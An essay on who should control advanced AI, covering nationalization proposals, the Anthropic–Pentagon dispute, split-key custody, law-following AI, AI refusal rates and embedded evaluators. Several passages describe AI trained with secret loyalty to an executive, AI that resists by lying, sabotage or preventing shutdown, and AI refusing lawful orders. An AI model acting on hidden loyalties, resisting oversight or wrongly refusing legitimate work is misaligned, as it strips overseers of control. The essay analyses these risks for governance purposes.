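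Security is another argument for government custody, since a government has intelligence agencies and soldiers to guard the weights. But governments have a mixed record of protecting secrets. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost.

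Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to take over AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He considers this a question of sovereignty because a few unelected people control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the takeover.

That act currently lets the president make companies put government orders first, but it doesn't authorize taking ownership of them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property. Congress could pass a law authorizing nationalization, but it probably couldn't remove the compensation requirement. A larger difficulty for Ackerman's argument is that he also objects to AI companies embedding themselves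 in the security state, and nationalization would give the security state direct control of their technology unless Congress created an independent body to hold it.

Adam Thierer rejects government control of AI altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that under both, officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and competition would no longer show which ones worked. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

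This argument is strong on innovation but weaker on power, because companies in a competitive market can produce excellent AI and still sell it to a government that wants to spy on its opponents. Thierer's concern about free speech is more relevant here, because a state that owned the main AI systems could influence what millions of people read.

### What a public stake would buy

Wu separates the question of which ownership arrangements redistribute AI's gains from that of which strengthen public oversight. Two deals from 2025 show that partial government ownership can bring a share of a company's profits without much control, or vice versa. The US government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When U.S. Steel was sold to a Japanese company, the government received a "golden share" that gave it no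 profits but let the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

The Intel stake could make the public richer without giving it much say. The golden share gives control to the president, who already commands the army. A stake would do more to divide power if a legislature or an independent trustee held a veto over decisions such as retraining a model or giving an agency exclusive access to it.

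### The case for private custody

The one great advantage of private custody is that it separates AI from armed force. A company has no army, and a government with an army must ask the company for the AI, so each can obstruct the other.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, doubts that this balance would survive very fast progress. The leading companies have recently been within a few months of each other. If AI greatly sped up AI research, the same few months could become an enormous lead. Suppose a system's ability, on some scale, doubles every six months. A company that is three months ahead then has a system 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every two weeks or so, the same three-month lead makes its system about 64 times as capable. (Researchers have no agreed scale of this kind, so the numbers only illustrate the effect.)

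The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained this AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons.

Keeping several companies at the same level could prevent this, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is instead interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party verifying both.

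Cotra's rule on sales conflicts with a common safety practice. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release and first gave it to selected companies so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A narrower rule could require developers to give access to courts, legislators and independent auditors rather than to anyone who can pay.

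One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization, with the president's officials controlling how companies train their models, was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Events in 2026 give this view some support.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated AI's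 surveillance capabilities.

The bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The government's version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, the department would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

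Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. In March the department formally designated the company a risk under two laws. But the military couldn't replace Claude immediately and allowed up to 180 days for its removal.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside one designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Both sides agreed that the department could choose its suppliers, so the dispute was over whether it could punish a supplier for refusing.

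Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department, arguing that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a supplier of a mission-critical system shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. This is a serious democratic objection, because voters elected the president, not Anthropic's executives, and a different company might use a similar veto for worse reasons.

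On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch," but the judges answered that it still shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and that the department couldn't keep using an old one forever. On custody, Judge Lin gave more weight to who controlled the model after delivery, while the appeals court gave more weight to who trained the next one.

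Judge Neomi Rao had also called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern would apply equally to any company that replaced Anthropic.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk can make a company give up restrictions it would otherwise keep. For example, a company that values its restrictions at 5 units will not drop them for a government contract worth 2. If refusing also costs it 20 units of other business, it will drop them, and nobody outside the negotiation may learn that it had doubts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

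On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

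So far, a supplier has been able to refuse the government and survive, but its refusal didn't stop the government from using AI as it wished. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting the supplier, Anthropic. They could do so because they worked, or had worked, outside the office that made the decision.

### Why competing suppliers make refusal weaker

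Buying from several companies protects a government against a hidden loyalty in one company's AI. It also makes it easier to find a company that will carry out an unlawful order. If each of *n* suppliers independently agrees with probability *a*, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If all *n* custodians must agree, the chance is only *a*ⁿ. A rule between these extremes might require three approvals out of four. Suppose each body approves 90 percent of lawful orders and 40 percent of unlawful ones.

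| Approvals needed | Lawful orders that go ahead | Unlawful orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Almost 100% | 87% |
| 2 of 4 | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 18% |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 3% |

With a single supplier, 40 percent of unlawful orders would go ahead, rising to 87 percent with four interchangeable suppliers, because the government needs only one of them to agree. Requiring three of the four to approve an order would stop most unlawful orders and few lawful ones. Requiring all four to approve would block a third of lawful orders, which could be disastrous in a war.

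These figures assume that custodians decide independently, but four companies that feared the same blacklist might all agree. A legislature could solve part of the problem by writing a limit into law, such as a ban on mass surveillance, which a ministry couldn't escape by changing suppliers.

### Safeguards on access and instructions

Engineers can enforce joint approval by encrypting a model's weights and dividing the key so that, for example, any three of four custodians can unlock the model together but two cannot. Britain and the United States used a physical version of this for the Thor nuclear missiles based in England from 1958 to 1963, which needed an officer from each country to launch. But once the custodians have unlocked an AI model, whoever runs the computer might copy it, so the hardware would also have to prevent copying. The custodians would have to approve retraining as well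 as use.

Logs help only if someone outside the agency can read them, and even the supplier couldn't see the risk scores in the government's version of Claude. A court or legislative committee with the right to read the logs would also need staff with security clearance.

Equal access would give rival branches of government the same AI. A legislature could use it to look for loopholes in a proposed emergency decree, and a court could use it to test a ministry's evidence. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups for this reason. But a ministry that can run 10,000 copies has a large advantage over a court that can run only ten, so the law would also need to guarantee the other branches computing power that the ministry couldn't cut.

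Published rules on whom an AI obeys would let outsiders know what to test. Such rules would need to rank the law above the head of state, for example, and specify who may change the ranking. But a company or ministry could publish one set of rules and train the system on another. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine the training data and code for secret loyalties, and that security measures apply to senior executives as well as outsiders.

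### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen," which would break the law for the people they serve. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They consider the requirement most important in high-stakes settings such as government.

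Requiring an AI to obey the law doesn't prevent abuses that the law permits. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about uses that might have been legal, so a law-following AI might have carried out the surveillance that Anthropic's contract banned. A ruler who controls the legislature could also legalize an abuse before ordering it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further. It points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to consider itself one of those "many hands." Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved remain accountable and whether they are acting openly. These criteria cover lawful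 abuses, but they also require Claude to make political judgments on which people disagree. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and specialized models may not fit it fully.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 ranks human control above an AI's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

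An AI that can refuse its government's orders can check the government's power, but it also reduces human control. The appeals court judges took this loss of control seriously, calling it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation.

If unlawful orders are rare, even a very accurate AI could be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the AI refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and 0.1 percent of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse about 1,000. Commanders who found that ten of every eleven refusals were mistakes would soon demand a way to override them.

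An AI that refuses a task declines it and says so, while one that resists might lie, sabotage equipment or prevent people from switching it off. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse but should not undermine human oversight by resisting. An AI could also refuse tasks while meeting Microsoft's requirement that it accept shutdown. People would therefore keep the final say, but a ruler who controlled training could retrain the AI to comply.

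AI refusal is therefore only as strong as the rules on retraining. If a ruler needed the approval of a court or several custodians to change what an AI refuses, its refusal would give people time to decide. Humans would still control the system, but no single person could remove its limits overnight. A fast appeal to a judge or a second commander could correct mistaken refusals.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

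In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun to receive such access. METR will publish its results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

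METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In a May review, METR (2026) examined the argument that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe by automating research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report afterward. In another review in October, METR called a different part of Anthropic's risk case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," although its best guess was still that the risk was low. An evaluator can therefore publish serious criticism of a company that grants it access.

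OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more limited program that began in November. OpenAI chose four organizations to take part: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can learn what it couldn't check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

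OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank can't expel its supervisor, and the supervisor can penalize the bank.

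Under Lindberg's definition of accountability, these evaluators provide information and explanation but no punishment. Their reports could still be valuable if regulators, customers or investors acted on them. A team inside Anthropic can examine how the company trains Claude, but it can't see what orders a ministry gives to a copy running on the ministry's servers. To detect political misuse, someone would have to do the same job inside the ministry.

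### Anthropic's leaked bill

A law could make such checks permanent, but companies help to write the laws that bind them. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

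The role for courts has some merit, given what happened to Anthropic. An official who could block any model at will could threaten a company that refused an order. But a requirement to prove imminent catastrophe would make it very hard to stop a slow accumulation of power. Without licensing, companies might also choose the most lenient evaluators.

The bill's thresholds for intervention are about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman criticizes them as permission to cause anything less. That is unfair, since other laws would still apply to smaller harms, and California's SB 53 uses similar figures. But both sets of thresholds would not cover political surveillance that injured nobody and damaged no property.

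### Chips, electricity and allies

A government that needed nothing from its own citizens might still need other countries. No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. The holder of an AI system also needs electricity, cooling equipment and spare parts.

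Such dependence can produce concessions. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Later that year the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended some export controls as part of a deal in which China eased the restrictions for a year.

A chip embargo works slowly. If rivals doubled their computing power every year, a country that could buy no new chips would fall behind by a factor of eight in three years, but its existing chips would keep working. Falling behind would be a serious threat to a government in a military race. It would worry a government less if that government mainly wanted to watch its own people, because surveillance doesn't require better computers than its rivals have.

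Foreign suppliers also have their own interests. China used rare earths to protect its trade, and the United States restricts chip exports mainly for national security. Other countries sanctioned apartheid South Africa partly to help its Black majority, but only after decades of campaigning. Many countries still buy oil from harsh autocracies. An ally would be more useful to citizens if it held a formal part of custody, such as one share of the key to the weights, and could refuse at once, but few governments would willingly give another country that power over their army.

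### Comparing the arrangements

In the table, (E) marks a judgment that rests at least partly on evidence from a comparable case, and (A) marks one that rests on argument alone.

| | Voters | Courts and legislatures | Staff who refuse or leak | Suppliers or custodians who refuse | Chips, energy and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single government project | Can remove its leaders, but can't see secret misuse (A) | Have legal power, but secrecy can delay them (E) | Few people, under one command (A) | None (A) | Slow pressure from abroad (A) |
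| Regulated private firms | Act only through the government (A) | Can restrain a firm that is weaker than the state (A) | Employees expose some wrongdoing (E) | A firm can refuse the state, at a high price (E) | The host country can cut the power (A) |
| Several suppliers to government | Can remove the officials who give the orders (A) | Can review penalties on suppliers, but slowly (E) | People in several organizations know something (A) | Weak if another supplier will agree (A) | Suppliers may share the same chipmakers (A) |
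| Split custody | Can remove only the elected custodians (A) | Strong if a court or legislature holds a veto (A) | People in several organizations know something (A) | Strong at first, but may erode in emergencies (E) | A foreign custodian could refuse at once (A) |

The evidence comes from the Minab investigation, corporate fraud, the Anthropic case and nuclear weapons. None of these involved AI that could replace most of a government's workers, so even the cells marked (E) may not apply to such AI.

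Split custody has the best chance of stopping a ruler who has captured one institution, but it is also the hardest arrangement to keep in place. A country could reserve it for the few actions that would let a ruler govern without other people's cooperation: retraining the AI, using it to monitor the public, and giving it control of weapons inside the country. Each would need approval from several institutions. Ministries could still buy AI from competing suppliers to process tax returns or schedule hospital appointments, where delays would do more harm than a veto would prevent.
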